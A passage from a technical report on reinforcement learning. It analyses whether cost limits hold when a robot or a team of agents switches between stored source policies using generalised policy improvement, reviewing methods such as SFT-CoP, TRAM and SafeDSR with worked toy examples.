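To turn the inequality into a promise about a limit $d$, the designer needs a source policy with room to spare. Suppose source $i$ has a cost below $d$ from the start $s_0$, and no policy can earn more than $V_{\text{top}}$ from there. Then the composite keeps within the limit from $s_0$ whenever

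$$\lambda\;\ge\;\frac{V_{\text{top}}-V_i(s_0)}{d-C_i(s_0)}.$$

In the loop, starting from depot A, source 2 stops at once, so its reward and cost are both 0. No policy can earn more than 10 and the limit is 1, so any penalty of 10 or more is enough. In the crossing, both source policies use up the whole limit of 2, so the formula would divide by zero. If the designer adds a third policy that drives slowly throughout, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0, a penalty of (10 − 2)/2 = 4 is enough.

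### What one penalty can select

These penalties are larger than necessary. In each of the small examples, the composite's behaviour changes at a single value of $\lambda$:

| Example | Limit | Below the threshold | Above the threshold | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, from A | 1 | $\lambda<1$: reward 10, cost 10 | $\lambda>1$: reward 0, cost 0 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Crossing | 2 | $\lambda<2$: reward 10, cost 4 | $\lambda>2$: reward 2, cost 0 | reward 6, cost 2 |
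| Solvent and furnace room | 0 | $\lambda<2$: reward 5, cost 1 | $\lambda>2$: reward 3, cost 0 | reward 3, cost 0 |
| Single decision (a, b or c) | 0 | $\lambda<2$: reward 3, cost 1 | $\lambda>2$: reward 1, cost 0 | reward 1, cost 0 |

When the limit is 0, a high enough penalty works well. With $\lambda>2$, the robot leaves by the yard if it has collected solvent and crosses the furnace room if it has walked past the store, so it earns 3 safely either way. More generally, if some source policy has no cost from the current state, the inequality at the top of the section shows that, for any $\lambda$, the composite earns at least as much as that policy. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough $\lambda$ also brings the composite's cost down to 0.

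The loop and the crossing allow a positive amount of hazard, and in these examples no penalty $\lambda$ makes the behaviour the designer wants score strictly highest. In the loop, the limit permits exactly one trip from A. After the penalty, making no trips scores 0, one trip scores $1-\lambda$, and endless trips score $10(1-\lambda)$. The robot therefore scores highest by going forever if $\lambda<1$ and by never setting out if $\lambda>1$. At $\lambda=1$ all three options tie, and the robot would make exactly one trip only if its tie-breaking rule told it to go from A and stop at B.

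The crossing has the same problem at $\lambda=2$, and a longer route makes the jump in cost bigger. With ten stretches, the composite's cost is 20 just below the threshold and 0 just above it, while the limit remains 2. So even careful tuning of $\lambda$ leaves the designer to choose between a policy that far exceeds the limit and one that leaves the whole allowance unused.

### SFT-CoP and the price of a constraint

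Feng and colleagues turned the penalised score into a complete method called SFT-CoP, short for Successor Feature Transfer for Constrained Policies. They write the constraint as a utility that must stay above a threshold $\tau$. In terms of cost, their rule is

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\big\{Q_i(s,a)-\lambda\,C_i(s,a)\big\}.$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, a standard way to replace a limit with a penalty. The correct weight $\lambda^*$ minimises the highest value of $V^\pi-\lambda(C^\pi-d)$ over all policies. At that weight, the highest value equals the best reward achievable within the limit.

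*Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) proposes a method with a similar name but an unrelated purpose. "Constrained GPI" puts upper and lower bounds on the estimated values of new tasks. It is meant for cases where a neural network's estimates may be far off, such as when an agent trained to approach certain goals now has to avoid them. The constraints apply to the estimates and do not limit hazardous behaviour.

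The main theoretical result for SFT-CoP bounds how far the composite falls short of the best constrained policy. Let $Q_\lambda$ stand for the reward action-value plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the utility exceeds $\tau$, and let $w_c$ be the weights that define the utility. Quantities with subscript $i$ belong to the task for which source $i$ was the best policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the stored values. Then

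$$Q^{\pi^*}_{\lambda^*}-Q^{\pi}_{\lambda}\le\min_i\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\lVert w-w_i\rVert+\phi_{\max}\lVert\lambda^*w_c-\lambda_i^*w_{c,i}\rVert+|\lambda^*-\lambda|+\epsilon(1+\lambda)\Big)+2\tau|\lambda^*-\lambda_i^*|.$$

The bound is small when some source task had a similar reward, constraint and $\lambda^*$, and when the estimate of $\lambda^*$ for the new task is good. Feng and colleagues conclude that a good estimate of $\lambda^*$ is important for transfer.

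The bound doesn't guarantee that the composite stays within the cost limit. Its left side combines reward and cost, so a large reward can offset a large violation. In the loop, the best constrained policy from A is source 1, whose combined value is 1 − 1 × (1 − 1) = 1. The composite with $\lambda=0$ has a combined value of 10 because its cost has zero weight. The left side is therefore 1 − 10 = −9, so the composite scores higher than the best constrained policy on this measure, even though it incurs ten times the permitted cost.

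Even a perfect estimate of $\lambda^*$ would not guarantee a safe policy. The correct multiplier is 1 in the loop and 2 in the crossing, and the options tie at exactly these values. A Lagrange multiplier gives the right value for the constrained problem, but several policies can share that value, and some of them break the limit.

### Why the estimated price is zero for a library of safe policies

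Computing $\lambda^*$ exactly would mean solving the new task, which would defeat the purpose of reusing old policies. SFT-CoP estimates the price from the source policies alone:

$$\hat\lambda\in\arg\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_i\big\{V_i(s)+\lambda\,(d-C_i(s))\big\}.$$

The algorithm starts at $\lambda=0$. At each iteration, it finds the source policy that maximizes the expression in braces, then raises $\lambda$ if that policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below 0, if the policy is under the limit. Feng and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes, $\lambda$ converges to an optimal value for the library, where the library includes random mixtures of the source policies.

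The published update, $\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\lambda-\eta(V_r-\tau)\}$, appears to contain a misprint. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $V_r$ is the expected *reward*, but the convergence proof requires the slope of the bracketed expression with respect to $\lambda$, which is the expected utility minus $\tau$. As printed, the update would push the penalty towards 0 whenever the source policy earned a good reward, however dangerous it was. The code seems to have used the utility, because the estimated penalty reduced failures in the experiments compared with no penalty.

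A more serious problem remains after correcting the misprint. If every source policy keeps within the limit from the current state, $d-C_i(s)$ is never negative, so none of the expressions in braces decreases as $\lambda$ rises, and neither does their maximum. The minimum is therefore at $\lambda=0$, where the algorithm starts, so $\lambda$ stays at 0 and SFT-CoP chooses the same action as ordinary GPI.

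So the method adds no protection when every policy in the library has a safety certificate from every state, which is when a designer might feel safest. The penalty rises only when the source policy with the best reward breaks the limit on the new task. That may well be common in transfer, where hazards can change along with rewards, but it doesn't happen in the loop.

At depot A, source 1 contributes $1+\lambda(1-1)=1$ to the maximum and source 2 contributes $0+\lambda(1-0)=\lambda$. The larger of the two has its minimum value, 1, for any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and the robot sets off for every $\lambda$ in that range except 1. At B the two sources swap roles and the numbers are the same.

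Feng and colleagues re-estimate the price as the robot moves, either at every state or periodically, because the optimal price depends on the state. But each new estimate uses the original threshold, without subtracting the cost already incurred. In the loop, the robot arrives at B, again finds that any price from 0 to 1 is optimal, and goes back to A, for a total cost of 10.

At the crossing's midpoint M, after a fast first stretch, source 1 contributes $1+2\lambda$ and source 2 contributes 5, so the algorithm again returns $\lambda = 0$ and the robot drives fast. If the designer replaced the original limit with the remaining budget, which is 0 at M, the contributions would be 1 and $5-2\lambda$. The estimate of $\lambda$ would then rise to about 2, making slow driving competitive.

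### How SFT-CoP performed

Feng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Task | Charge for hazard | Limit on discounted cost | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room | collect objects on a 13-by-13 grid and reach a goal | 0.1 per trap | 0.000005 | 0.95 |
| Reacher | move a two-link arm to a target | 0.1 in an unsafe region | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| SafetyGym | drive a robot to a goal, touching buttons on the way | 1 on entering a trap | 0.001 | 0.99 |

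In Four-Room, the agent went through 128 tasks of 20,000 steps each, with new object values in each task. Reacher had four training tasks and eight test tasks. In SafetyGym, one of the two buttons was inside a trap, and in two of the four tasks that button gave a higher reward than the safe one (4 versus 1 and 5 versus 2).

SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures among the transfer methods. The others included GPI with the cost added to the reward, which amounts to a fixed penalty of 1, and a risk-aware method that penalises variance. Two methods that learn each task without a library, Constrained Policy Optimization and a form of Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier, did poorly in the training time allowed. On Reacher, Constrained Policy Optimization needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy, but each task lasted only 100,000.

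In a separate Four-Room comparison, estimating the penalty led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Less frequent estimation led to more failures, but still fewer than either fixed value. The result for a penalty of 1 is unsurprising, since a trap then subtracts 0.1 from the score and a single object can add up to 1, enough to outweigh crossing several traps.

Much of the safety gain seems to come from the penalty rather than from combining policies. When Feng and colleagues kept the estimated penalty but dropped the rule that compares several source policies, the agent failed about as often and collected less reward. Some of the remaining failures came from random exploration. Failures in Four-Room almost stopped when exploration was switched off after task 64.

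The limits in Four-Room and SafetyGym were so close to 0 that each source policy was allowed almost no hazard, which left little for a composite to add up. The Four-Room limit is one twenty-thousandth of the safety cost of a single trap. Judging by the small examples, a penalty should work well under these conditions.

The Reacher limit allows more unsafe behaviour than it appears to (own working). An arm that enters an unsafe region after 22 safe steps and stays there has a discounted cost of at most $0.1\times0.9^{22}/(1-0.9)\approx0.098$, which is within the limit. In a 500-step episode, the arm could therefore spend more than 95% of its time in the unsafe region and still meet the constraint. This makes the number of failures in that environment more informative than whether the policy met its formal constraint.

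### Scoring risk instead of cost

An earlier line of work changed the score in a different way. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, replace the expected return with its entropic utility. For a random return $R$ and a number $\beta\ne0$, this is

$$U_\beta[R]=\frac1\beta\log E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]\;\approx\;E[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[R].$$

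A negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse. For example, an even chance of losing 20 or nothing averages −10, but with $\beta=-0.1$ its entropic utility is about −14.3 (own working).

Gimelfarb and colleagues prove a version of the GPI theorem for this score. If the agent knows each source policy's entropic utility exactly and picks the action with the highest one, the composite's entropic utility is at least as high as every source policy's, at every state and time step. The proof works because the entropic utility preserves order, increases by $x$ when the return increases by a fixed amount $x$, and satisfies a step-by-step recursion like the one for ordinary values. They mention conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, as one risk measure that would be difficult to fit into their framework.

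In practice, the agent uses the approximation on the right. It stores each policy's successor features $\psi$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores an action as $\psi\cdot w+\tfrac{\beta}{2}w^\top\Sigma w$. Changing the task then requires only a new $w$, as in ordinary GPI.

Their opening example is a grid with two types of trap, in which the agent's moves are partly random. Entering a trap ends the episode at a fixed cost. One source policy was trained with a cost of 20 for both types and learned a safe route. The other was trained with a cost of 0 for both and learned a hazardous route. In the new task, the first type costs 20 and the second costs 0. Both source policies were optimal for their own tasks with $\beta=-0.1$.

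Gimelfarb and colleagues then built two composites from these policies and ran them 5,000 times. The composite that scored actions by entropic utility joined parts of the two routes into the best risk-averse path for the new task. The one that scored actions by expected return did not find that path, even though its source policies came from risk-averse training. The risk aversion was lost because the score used to choose between the source policies did not account for risk. The same problem arises when that score leaves out safety costs.

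In a version of Four-Room where traps went off with a small probability, the risk-aware composite's failures gradually declined over 128 tasks. Ordinary GPI's failures rose slightly, though it collected more reward. On Reacher, the risk-aware agent hovered as close to the target as it could without entering the risky region around the target.

However, penalizing variance is a poor substitute for limiting cost. The loop has no randomness, so every policy's return has zero variance and its entropic utility equals its ordinary return. If the cost is separate from the reward, the risk-aware composite shuttles between the depots and has a cost of 10, as ordinary GPI does.

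Penalising variance also penalises unexpectedly high rewards. Feng and colleagues placed objects in Four-Room that paid a positive reward 5% of the time, and the risk-aware agent left them alone. Suppose such an object is worth 2 (own working). Its average value is 0.1 and its variance is 0.19, so with $\beta=-2$ its approximate score is 0.1 − 0.19 = −0.09. The exact entropic utility is about 0.025, which is positive because the object can only add reward, so the agent's avoidance comes from the approximation rather than the theorem.

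### Penalties attached to whole policies

Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *TRAM*, consider a designer who learns about a hazard only after training, such as a new keep-out zone, and can't retrain. Their method computes one risk figure $\rho_i$ for each source policy, based on its occupancy from the usual starting states, and stores it. At each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

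$$Q_i(s,a)-\kappa\,\rho_i ,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The risk can be any suitable function of occupancy, including the share of time near a barrier or the distance from some reference behaviour. This is more flexible than a sum of step costs and takes very little computation, since the agent only has to look up $\rho_i$.

This penalty is weak because it applies to the source policy as a whole and is the same for every state and action. In the loop (own working), let $\rho_i$ be the expected cost from A, which is 1 for source 1 and 0 for source 2. Source 2 then carries no penalty, and under it going scores 1.9 from A and at least 1 from B. Stopping scores at most 0 in both states, so the robot keeps shuttling however large $\kappa$ is. Penalising $C_i(s,a)$ would have stopped it once $\lambda$ exceeded 1, because $C_i(s,a)$ includes the cost of setting out.

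Chehade and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method can optionally discard any source policy whose own risk is too high, but they say this step does not certify the composite, because switching between the remaining policies can change the occupancy. Both policies in the loop would pass that step. Chehade and colleagues also prove bounds on the loss in reward and in a risk-adjusted score, but they state that neither bound ensures that a hard constraint holds. They report lower risk with reward preserved in grid worlds, robot simulations and a language-model test.

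### Adjusting the penalty from the composite's own cost

A designer can also run the policy, measure what it costs and adjust the penalty. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, do this for a single policy. Their agent, SafeDSR, learns one set of successor features and separate weights for reward and cost. After every episode it updates the penalty by

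$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(C_{\text{ep}}-d)\},$$

where $C_{\text{ep}}$ is the cost of that episode and $\alpha$ the step size. SFT-CoP estimates its price from what the source policies would cost, whereas this update uses the cost of the policy that is running. It would therefore react to a composite that broke the limit even if every source policy complied.

Such an update can guarantee only that the cost limit is met on average. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) analyses a similar rule and proves that the average measured cost exceeds the limit by at most the total rise in the penalty, divided by the product of the step size and the number of episodes. If the penalty grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the long-run average meets the limit. The paper notes that this doesn't bound how many individual episodes exceed the limit.

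The crossing shows how wide that gap can be (own working). If the composite starts with $\lambda=0$ and uses a step size of 0.15, it drives fast on both stretches for the first seven journeys. Each journey costs 4 and raises the penalty by 0.3, so the penalty reaches 2.1. On the eighth journey it drives slowly throughout, and the penalty falls to 1.8. From then on it alternates between journeys that cost 4 and journeys that cost 0. After 107 journeys the average cost is 2.13 and approaching the limit of 2, but 57 of those journeys cost twice the limit. The average reward approaches 6, which either source policy earns on every journey without breaking the limit.

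The method also depends on cost estimates that identify the hazardous actions. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives a one-step problem in which the learned cost estimate misses an unsafe action, so the penalty rises forever and the policy stays unsafe. The same failure can occur in the single decision between a, b and c if the cost estimates come only from runs of the source policies. The agent may then estimate the cost of c as 0, and no penalty, however large, lowers c's score.

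Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR on navigation through one, two or three rooms, with a cost of 1 for every step in a hazardous cell and a budget of 5. With two or three rooms, it was the only method that combined a high average reward with an average cost within the budget. Despite these averages, many episodes missed the goal, broke the budget or both. By the end of training, SafeDSR reached the goal within budget in over 60% of episodes with two rooms and over 30% with three. With one room, it did so in about 70% of episodes, while two methods with a more elaborate rule for adjusting the penalty exceeded 80%. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeDSR but ran most of the other methods with default settings.

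Girstl and colleagues' other result matters more for reuse. They trained an agent around a diamond-shaped hazard, then changed the hazard's shape and relearned only the reward and cost weights, leaving the successor features unchanged. The agent soon found paths suited to the new hazard, even when the safe and unsafe areas had swapped places. Like a GPI agent with one source policy, it was still using predictions based on its old behaviour. Girstl and colleagues say that the successor features need retraining too if the policy changes too much.

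Some designers leave safety out of the score and rely on a separate controller. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues, 2024) combines successor features and GPI with a backup controller that corrects any action about to take a satellite out of bounds. The features in the score cover things such as inspection and fuel, while the backup controller guards against entering an unsafe state, whichever policy proposed the action.

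### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the failure seen in the loop and the crossing, where every source policy stays within the limit on the new task but the composite exceeds it. To isolate that failure, researchers would have to freeze a library of source policies, check each one on the new task against a limit well above 0, and then run the composite from the same starting states, with and without a penalty.

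None of these experiments directly tests switching between policies that are each safe on their own. In the trap grid, one source policy was trained with harmless traps and was never safe for the new task. Chehade and colleagues deliberately train their source policies without regard to risk, to keep the library varied, and SafeDSR has only one policy. The closest to a direct test is the Four-Room run in which Feng and colleagues set the penalty to 0. It had more failures than the runs with an estimated penalty, but the agent was still learning and exploring at random, and they do not report how many of the source policies would have met the limit on those tasks by themselves.

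## When does the guarantee on reward fail as well?

Adding a penalty for safety cost to the reward bounds the composite policy's cost only because the GPI theorem guarantees that the composite scores at least as well as every source policy. If the composite can score lower than a source policy, the bound on cost fails too. The theorem assumes exact action-values and a single decision-maker, but learned values are rarely exact, and in a team each agent may choose for itself.

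### Errors in the stored values

When each action-value may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the composite's shortfall against the best source policy is, by the bound of Barreto and colleagues given earlier, at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the agent may overrate a bad action by $\epsilon$ and underrate a good one by $\epsilon$, so it may choose an action that is $2\epsilon$ worse. It can repeat the mistake at every step, and the discounted losses add up to $2\epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 0.2/0.01 = 20. Ordinary improvement of a single policy has the same bound.

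If $\epsilon$ is the error in reward minus penalty, the earlier bound on the composite's cost gains a third term:

$$C^\pi(s)\;\le\;C_i(s)+\frac{V^\pi(s)-V_i(s)}{\lambda}+\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}.$$

In the loop, an estimation error of 0.1 can lower the true score by 0.5 (own working). With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of $\lambda=1.05$, each trip earns 1 and has a cost of 1, so it changes the score by −0.05, and the robot does best to stop at once. At A, the highest true score for going is −0.05, which comes from making one trip and then stopping. If the estimate is 0.1 too high, going appears to score 0.05, against 0 for stopping. The same error at B makes going look better there too, so the robot shuttles forever, and its true score is −0.05 × 10 = −0.5.

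That loss is only a quarter of the 2 that the bound allows, because the reward of 10 offsets nearly all of the penalty of 10.5. But the robot's safety cost has risen from 0 to 10. With a penalty of 1.001 per unit of cost, an error just above 0.001 would set the robot going. Its score would fall by only 0.01, but its cost would still rise to 10. A small loss in score therefore doesn't show that the extra cost is small.

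A larger penalty gives some protection. At $\lambda=2$, a trip lowers the score by 1, so errors below 0.5 in both estimates can't make going look better than stopping. However, a larger penalty also magnifies errors in the cost estimates. If the reward values are accurate to within $\epsilon_r$ and the costs to within $\epsilon_c$, the penalised score is accurate only to within $\epsilon_r+\lambda\epsilon_c$. The earlier condition for keeping within a limit $d$ becomes (own working)

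$$\lambda\left(d-C_i(s_0)-\frac{2\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma}\right)\;\ge\;V_{\text{top}}-V_i(s_0)+\frac{2\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

When the term in $\epsilon_c$ is at least as large as the source policy's room to spare, the left side is no longer positive and raising $\lambda$ doesn't help. In the loop, source 2's room to spare from A is 1, so a cost error of 0.05 is enough to invalidate the proof. The robot would still behave well under a large penalty, because a trip that costs 1 would still appear to cost at least 0.95.

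The failure actually occurs if each trip has a cost of only 0.05 and the limit is also 0.05. Both source policies still stay within the limit from every state. But an error of 0.05 can make a single trip appear to have zero cost, so going scores 1 however large the penalty is. The robot then shuttles forever, at a total cost of 0.5, ten times the limit.

Values can also be wrong because the environment has changed since engineers learned them, as when a robot trained on dry floors has to work on wet ones. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend GPI to tasks that differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. Their scores use the new probabilities for the first step and the library's probabilities after that. One term in their bound on the loss is

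$$\frac{2\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\max\kappa ,$$

where $\kappa$ bounds the total difference in next-state probabilities between a library entry's environment and the new one. The maximum is over the whole library, because any entry can supply the winning score. One entry trained under different conditions can therefore weaken the bound even if all the others match.

The bound is also very loose. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert=1$, and one library environment differs from the new one by moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another, so $\kappa=0.02$. The term is then 36 (own working), although returns in this setting lie between −10 and 10, so they can't differ by more than 20.

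The size of an error in a model's values matters less than whether it changes the agent's choice. Nikulski and colleagues tested four learned models on a 3-by-4 grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The model trained on varying slip probabilities and a fixed step reward had the largest average error, 0.263, but chose the best action in 91.3% of states. A model trained on varying rewards and a fixed slip probability had a smaller average error, 0.186, but chose the best action in only 86.8% of states.

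In practice, the guarantee on reward may hold up fairly well. Hussing and colleagues tested max-following on simulated robot-arm tasks, using neural networks to estimate the values. It did at least as well as the best source policy in every case, and sometimes completed a task that neither source policy could. The corresponding theorem is much more demanding. The mean squared error it allows shrinks with the fourth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires an error 16 times smaller. The experiments measured return and task success, which wouldn't reveal an error like the one in the loop, where the score barely changes but the cost rises to its maximum.

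### Ties between source policies

Even with exact values, the theorem may not determine what the composite does. Hussing and colleagues give an example with three source policies, one that always moves right, one that always moves left and one that always moves up. Each earns 0 from the starting state, so a max-following agent may take any of the three actions. It never earns anything if it moves left or up, but if it moves right, it reaches a state where the policy that always moves up has the highest value, follows that policy, and then collects rewards for the rest of the episode.

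All of these composites satisfy the guarantee, which requires only that they earn at least 0 from the start. If each rewarded step also has a safety cost of 1, the composite's total cost may be 0 or close to the length of the episode, depending on how it breaks the first tie. The theorem sets a minimum for reward but no maximum. This is also why the cost could grow with the length of the episode in Hussing and colleagues' earlier example, where the gain over the best source policy can be arbitrarily large.

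Software often breaks ties by choosing the first entry in a list. In the crossing, the two source policies tie at the start, so a max-following robot that stays within the limit can exceed it if the library is reordered.

Breaking ties in favour of the lower forecast cost works in the loop at $\lambda=1$, where the robot would stop, but it doesn't help in the example with three directions. There, none of the source policies would reach a rewarded step from the start, so each has a forecast reward and a forecast cost of 0. The cost arises only after a later switch, which the forecasts leave out. The crossing has the same problem, because both source policies have a forecast cost of 2.

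Small errors can have the same effect as ties. In another of Hussing and colleagues' examples, exact max-following earns $H-2+2\varepsilon$ in an episode of $H$ steps. Errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the values can send the agent the other way at the first step, and it then earns 0. This is only slightly worse than the best source policy, so the theorem with errors still holds. If the rewarded steps are also the hazardous ones, the same error changes the cost by almost $H$.

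### Several agents choosing separately

In a team, composition itself can make the values wrong. Zhao and Li study "independent composition", in which each agent applies GPI to its own actions. The agent scores an action by the reward it would receive if its teammates followed one of the stored joint policies. But its teammates are also choosing their actions with GPI, so they may not follow that policy. From each agent's point of view, the environment has changed and its stored values are out of date.

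Their counterexample has two agents and two stages. If the agents choose the same action at the first stage, the team moves to state 0, and otherwise it moves to state 1. Each agent's reward depends on its own action and the current state. After applying the task's weights, the rewards are:

| Stage | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
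| First | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second, state 0 | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second, state 1 | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the better of two stored joint policies, agent 1 takes action 0 and agent 2 takes action 1. This leads to state 1, where both take action 0. The team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287.

Under independent composition, agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will take action 1, so it scores its own action 0 at 33 + 101 = 134 and its other action at 84. Agent 2 assumes that agent 1 will take action 0, and scores its own action 0 at 56 + 119 = 175 and action 1 at 153. Both agents therefore take action 0, and the team goes to state 0. There agent 1 can earn at most 60, so it gets 93 instead of 134. The team's total is 268, which is 19 less than the stored policy earns.

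A central planner that applied GPI to joint actions would earn 321, the maximum possible, so the loss comes from letting the agents choose separately.

Zhao and Li describe this result as doing worse than every policy in the library, but their inequality compares the team only with the best stored policy. In the example, the team earns 268, which is less than the first policy's 287 but more than the second policy's 213. The stronger claim does hold if the designer removes the second policy (own working). All the winning scores come from the first policy, so the team still earns 268, and the only policy left earns 287.

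The same mechanism can leave a safety penalty with no effect. Suppose two robots face a narrow doorway, and each earns 1 for going through (own working). If both go, they collide, at a safety cost of 1 each. In the first stored joint policy, robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, and in the second they swap roles. Neither policy causes a collision. Under independent composition, robot 1 scores its actions using the first policy, in which robot 2 waits, so going scores 1 with no penalty and waiting scores 0. Robot 2 does the same using the second policy, so both go and collide.

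No value of the penalty $\lambda$ prevents this, because neither winning score includes a collision. The team's true score is $2-2\lambda$, compared with 1 for either stored policy. With $\lambda=10$, the team scores −18.

### When separate choices are harmless

Zhao and Li give two conditions that together restore the guarantee:

- Selection alignment requires that the agents can build the best joint actions by each choosing its own part separately.
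- Value validity requires that the stored values remain correct for the newly composed team.

The counterexample meets the alignment condition, because each state has a single best joint action, but it fails the validity condition. The proof also requires alignment for the actions that score best under the library, which may differ from the best actions for the task.

Teammates can't make the stored values wrong if each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and the team's reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards. If each stored policy also uses only its own agent's state, the team is a set of separate decision processes, and the original GPI theorem applies to each one (own working). This covers robots working in separate rooms, including penalties for hazards that each robot meets alone.

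Zhao and Li also give a test for alignment, based on supermodularity, for agents with two actions, 0 and 1. A score is supermodular if the gain from one agent switching to action 1 never shrinks when other agents also switch to 1. When the differences between action values are linear in the features, the designer can check for supermodularity from the features and weights without running the team. It is sufficient that every feature is supermodular and every weight is at least 0.

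A safety penalty is a negative weight, so it can easily violate this condition. In the doorway, going adds 1 to the team's score if the other robot waits, but only $1-2\lambda$ if it also goes. The score meets the condition without a collision penalty but violates it with any positive penalty. The condition therefore rules out independent composition when the designer has told the robots to avoid each other.

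The alternative is the whole-team version of max-following, which Zhao and Li call "synchronised composition". At the doorway, the team would pick one of the two policies and avoid the collision. The guarantee on reward still holds because each agent's teammates act as assumed in the stored values. But the team can't combine agent 1's part of one policy with agent 2's part of another, even when the task gives the agents different goals.

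### What happened in the grid world and on the roads

Zhao and Li tested these rules on a 5-by-5 grid, where agents earn rewards for occupying valuable cells and lose 2 whenever a conflict over a cell blocks them. In one task, two agents compete for the same region. The returns over 40 steps depended on the probability that a conflict would block one of them:

| Probability of a block | Synchronised | Independent | Collision rate, independent |
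|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.52 | 38.77 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 31.36 | 29.96 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 31.27 | 21.04 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 31.24 | 7.07 | 0.369 |

With five agents and a probability of 1, independent composition had a return of −37.00, compared with 47.29 for synchronised composition. When two agents had separate regions, there were no collisions and independent composition did better, with a return of about 38 compared with about 23 for synchronised composition.

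These collisions resemble the failure at the doorway. The best of the four stored policies had a return of 31.52 without blocking and 31.24 with it, so it can't have caused many collisions, but the independently composed team collided often.

Out-of-date values are one cause of failure, and incomplete features are another. The agents' features left out the collision penalty, so no rule that relied on them could take collisions into account. When Zhao and Li added a fifth joint policy that sent both agents to the contested region, the return of synchronised composition fell from 31.24 to 7.08 at a blocking probability of 1, although the library still contained a policy worth 31.24. Independent composition had almost the same return, 7.07, apparently because it was also sending both agents to that region. Zhao and Li acknowledge that their guarantee for synchronised composition holds only if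 the stored scores match the true values, so the phrase "unconditionally safe" needs that qualification.

Zhao and Li also propose a learned rule, MA-USFA, which predicts each agent's successor features from its teammates' goals and trains a second network to choose among the stored policies. Unlike the fixed rules, it can learn from collisions during training. In the contested task with a blocking probability of 1, its return was 31.18, and adding the fifth policy made no difference. They say that it should at least match either fixed rule everywhere, but at a blocking probability of 0.75 its return was 30.71, lower than the 31.15 for synchronised composition.

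The larger test was a simulated network of 196 traffic signals in Manhattan, where each junction affects its neighbours. In one task all junctions had the same goal, and in the other each had its own:

| Task | Rule | Return | Completed trips | Mean wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Synchronised | 1993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| Shared goal | Independent | 2009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared goal | MA-USFA | 2165 | 518 | 6.60 |
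| Separate goals | Synchronised | 1527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Separate goals | Independent | 1515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Separate goals | MA-USFA | 1650 | 483 | 5.48 |

The two fixed rules performed about equally, and Zhao and Li do not claim that either is better. So independent composition did not collapse here as it had in the contested grid, even though the junctions were far from independent.

With a shared goal, both fixed rules did slightly worse than a single stored policy. Composing from a library of one joint policy simply reproduces that policy, which had a return of 2032 and a mean wait of 8.69 seconds. With five policies in the library, synchronised composition had a lower return of 1993 and a longer mean wait of 11.95 seconds. The theorem would rule out any such drop in return if the values were exact. The drop is only about 2%, and the traffic results don't include the spread across runs,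 so it may be partly noise.

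## Which restrictions on switching make a certificate carry over?

When a composite policy takes only actions that its source policies would take, its expected cost equals the first source policy's cost-to-go plus the expected total of the changes in cost-to-go at each switch. The first policy's certificate bounds its cost-to-go. A designer can bound the changes by restricting when the robot may switch, or can let it switch freely and test the composite directly. Proofs and numbers without a named source were derived for this report, and they assume exact cost estimates except where errors are discussed.

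### Switching only when the cost-to-go does not rise

Suppose the robot is following source $i$ when it reaches state $s$. Let it switch to source $j$ only if

$$C_j(s)\le C_i(s).$$

Source $i$ always passes this test, so the robot always has a policy to follow. It follows the policy with the highest value among those that pass. At the start, it chooses among the policies with a cost-to-go of at most $d$.

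The proof follows from the sum over switches. Since no switch raises the cost-to-go, the composite's cost is at most the first policy's cost-to-go from the start, which is at most $d$. The bound still holds when transitions are random, because the test applies in whatever state the robot reaches. The later policies don't need certificates, since a policy that would break the limit from the start can take over in a state where little of its cost remains.

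In the loop, with a limit of 1, the robot starts at A with source 1 and goes to B. It can't switch to source 2 there, because source 2 would go at a cost of 1, while source 1 would stop at no cost. The robot stops with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the best result within the limit. In the crossing, a robot that drives fast to M with source 1 can't switch to source 2, because that would raise its cost-to-go from 0 to 2.

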